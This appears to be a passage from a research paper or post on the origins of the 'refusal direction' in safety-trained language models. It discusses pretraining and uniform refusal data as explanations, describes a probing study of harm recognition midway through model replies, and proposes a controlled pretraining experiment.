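No single row distinguishes all five explanations, and several are compatible. Pretraining could supply a concept of harm and a weak tendency to refuse, and training on short refusals could then strengthen the link between the two along one direction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence for such a combination. It took the tokens that normally open an assistant's reply and inserted them partway through a harmful answer. Probes at those tokens could still detect the harm, and did so more clearly as the answer grew longer. The model still recognized harm throughout the reply, even though safety training had mostly affected the start.

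The common ancestry and easiest solution explanations also complement each other. If developers copy the same short refusals from public datasets or earlier chatbots, their training data will be uniform, and the gradient argument explains how uniform data produces one direction. Training a model on independently written but equally stereotyped refusals would help separate the two explanations. If the model also developed one dominant direction, stereotyped refusals would be enough to produce that direction, whether or not they were copied.

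Pretraining a model on filtered text is the most informative untested way to study pretraining's role. Researchers could pretrain two models of the same design, one on ordinary text and one on text without harmful topics or refusals, and give both the same safety training. If both developed an equally strong refusal direction, pretraining would matter little to whether the direction exists. Researchers could then fit a map between the models on neutral text to see whether the two directions also correspond. Each kind of text would need several pretraining runs.
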